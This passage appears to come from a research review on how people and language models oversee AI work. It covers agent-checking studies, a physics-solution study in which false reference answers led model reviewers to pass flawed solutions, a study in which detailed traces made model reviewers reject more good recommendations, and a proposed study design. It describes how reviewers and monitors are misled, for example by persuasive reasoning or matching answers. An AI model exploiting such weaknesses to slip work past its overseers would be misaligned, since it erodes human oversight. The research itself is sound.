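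Accepting every output would have scored 50%, so people were useful checkers with both interfaces. But they could browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves. No group did the tasks without the agent, so the study doesn't show whether checking the agent's work was quicker than doing the tasks from scratch. The researchers also wrote the checklists by hand, and automatically generated ones might be less reliable.

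Reviewers at work often look for shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Broken code can pass its tests, so this shortcut misses some of the errors a reviewer is there to catch. The interviews didn't measure how often that happened.

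Even a careful reader may not be able to tell which steps of an AI's reasoning trace mattered. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) intervened on individual steps to measure their effects, and concluded that people form a wrong account of the AI's reasoning when they read it. This matters when a reviewer has to find out what the AI relied on.

### When the reviewer is another model

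Organisations also use language models to check the reasoning of other models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), eight models checked 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions for errors. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had the right answer but an error in the reasoning.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed. A reviewer that flags everything scores 0.5. The models averaged 0.637 without the reference answer and 0.796 with it. This large gain doesn't necessarily mean the models checked reasoning better, because a rule that ignores the reasoning and flags every solution whose final answer differs from the reference would score 0.888.

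Giving the models the reference answer helped only where comparing answers was enough to catch the error. Their catch rate rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers, but fell by 8 points on the 24 solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning (95% interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3).

The researchers then gave seven of the models a false reference answer that matched a solution's wrong conclusion. The models flagged these solutions 39 percentage points less often than they had with no reference. In 177 instances, a model working without a reference had correctly identified the first faulty step. In 98 of these, the same model passed the solution when given the false reference.

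The result for right answers with faulty reasoning is less certain. There were only 24 such solutions, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of them. The error undermined the argument for the answer in just two. Most of the other errors were corrected later in the solution, occurred in side claims, or were slips that didn't affect the result. Yeadon and colleagues also found in a pilot that pairs of physicists agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step.

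**More accurate, or readier to reject?** A detailed trace could make a model better at telling good work from bad, or simply more suspicious of everything. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separated the two by having five models review restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the evidence was always on display. The accompanying trace ranged from nothing to a detailed account that claimed to have checked every requirement. Across 4,551 judgements, the results without labels showing which restaurant each piece of evidence described were:

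| | No trace | Detailed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations rejected | 99% | 100% |
| Good recommendations rejected | 39% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 70% |

The models became more likely to reject but no better at spotting errors. They already caught nearly every error without seeing a reasoning trace, so their detection could hardly have improved. Adding the missing labels reduced wrongful rejections, but longer traces still increased them in three of the five models. The other two, both versions of Claude Opus, hardly changed.

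Per 1,000 recommendations, the detailed trace leads reviewers to catch 7 more errors but also to reject 105 more good recommendations. It is therefore worth using only if missing an error is at least 15 times as bad as rejecting a good recommendation.

In the studies of people, seeing the reasoning mostly increased acceptance, but here it made model reviewers reject more often. The tasks and reasoning traces differ too much to show whether people and models respond in opposite ways, so tests on model reviewers can't replace tests on people.

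### The design of a decisive study

Most of the studies of people lack at least one comparison needed to judge whether reasoning makes a reviewer more valuable:

| Study | Task | Own judgement first | Answer-only group | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Exam problems | Only from people who said they knew the answer | Yes | 50%, by design |
| Chen and colleagues | Hiring | Yes | Yes | Better than people without the personality rating, worse than people with it |
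| Marusich and colleagues | Incomes and student results | No | Yes | 67% to 76% |
| Shu and colleagues | Spotting AI-written posts | No | No | 85.7% |
| Warren and colleagues | Fact-checking | No | Yes, with source documents | 50%, by design |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Checking an agent's work | No | No | 50%, by design |

A decisive study would ask participants for their own judgement first, then randomly assign them to see the AI's answer alone, the answer with its reasoning, or the answer with a fluent text of the same length that contains nothing useful about the case. If that text helps as much as the real reasoning, the benefit comes from persuasion. The answer-only group would get as much time to think as the other two, so that those groups don't gain merely from the delay.

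Researchers should score the AI alone on the same cases the reviewers judge, with correct and incorrect AI answers in the proportions reviewers would see at work. If a study makes half the answers wrong, accepting every answer looks worse than it would with a good AI.

In the running example, the trace that reveals unusual cases raises the reviewer's score from 784 to 814. A study would need about 2,800 independent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in overall accuracy. But the same trace cuts how often the reviewer follows the AI in unusual disagreements from 70% to 30%, while the persuasive trace raises it to 100%. About 20 such disagreements per group would be enough to detect either change, and roughly 200 cases would yield that many. A real study would need more, because decisions by the same person are related and real effects are probably smaller.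 It should still define the kinds of disagreement in advance and compare how often reviewers follow the AI within each.

Participants should judge the answer and the argument separately. The cases should include right answers with flawed reasoning, and at least some of the flaws should be in steps the conclusion depends on. With 24 such cases, as in the physics study, the margin of error on one reviewer's catch rate is about 20 percentage points, and with 100 it falls to about 10.

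Finally, the study should record how long each review takes, including reading time. The helpful trace prevents 30 errors per 1,000 cases, which at the prices used earlier is worth 15,000, or 15 per case. A review without the trace also costs 15, so the trace is worth showing only if reading it adds less than 15 to that cost.
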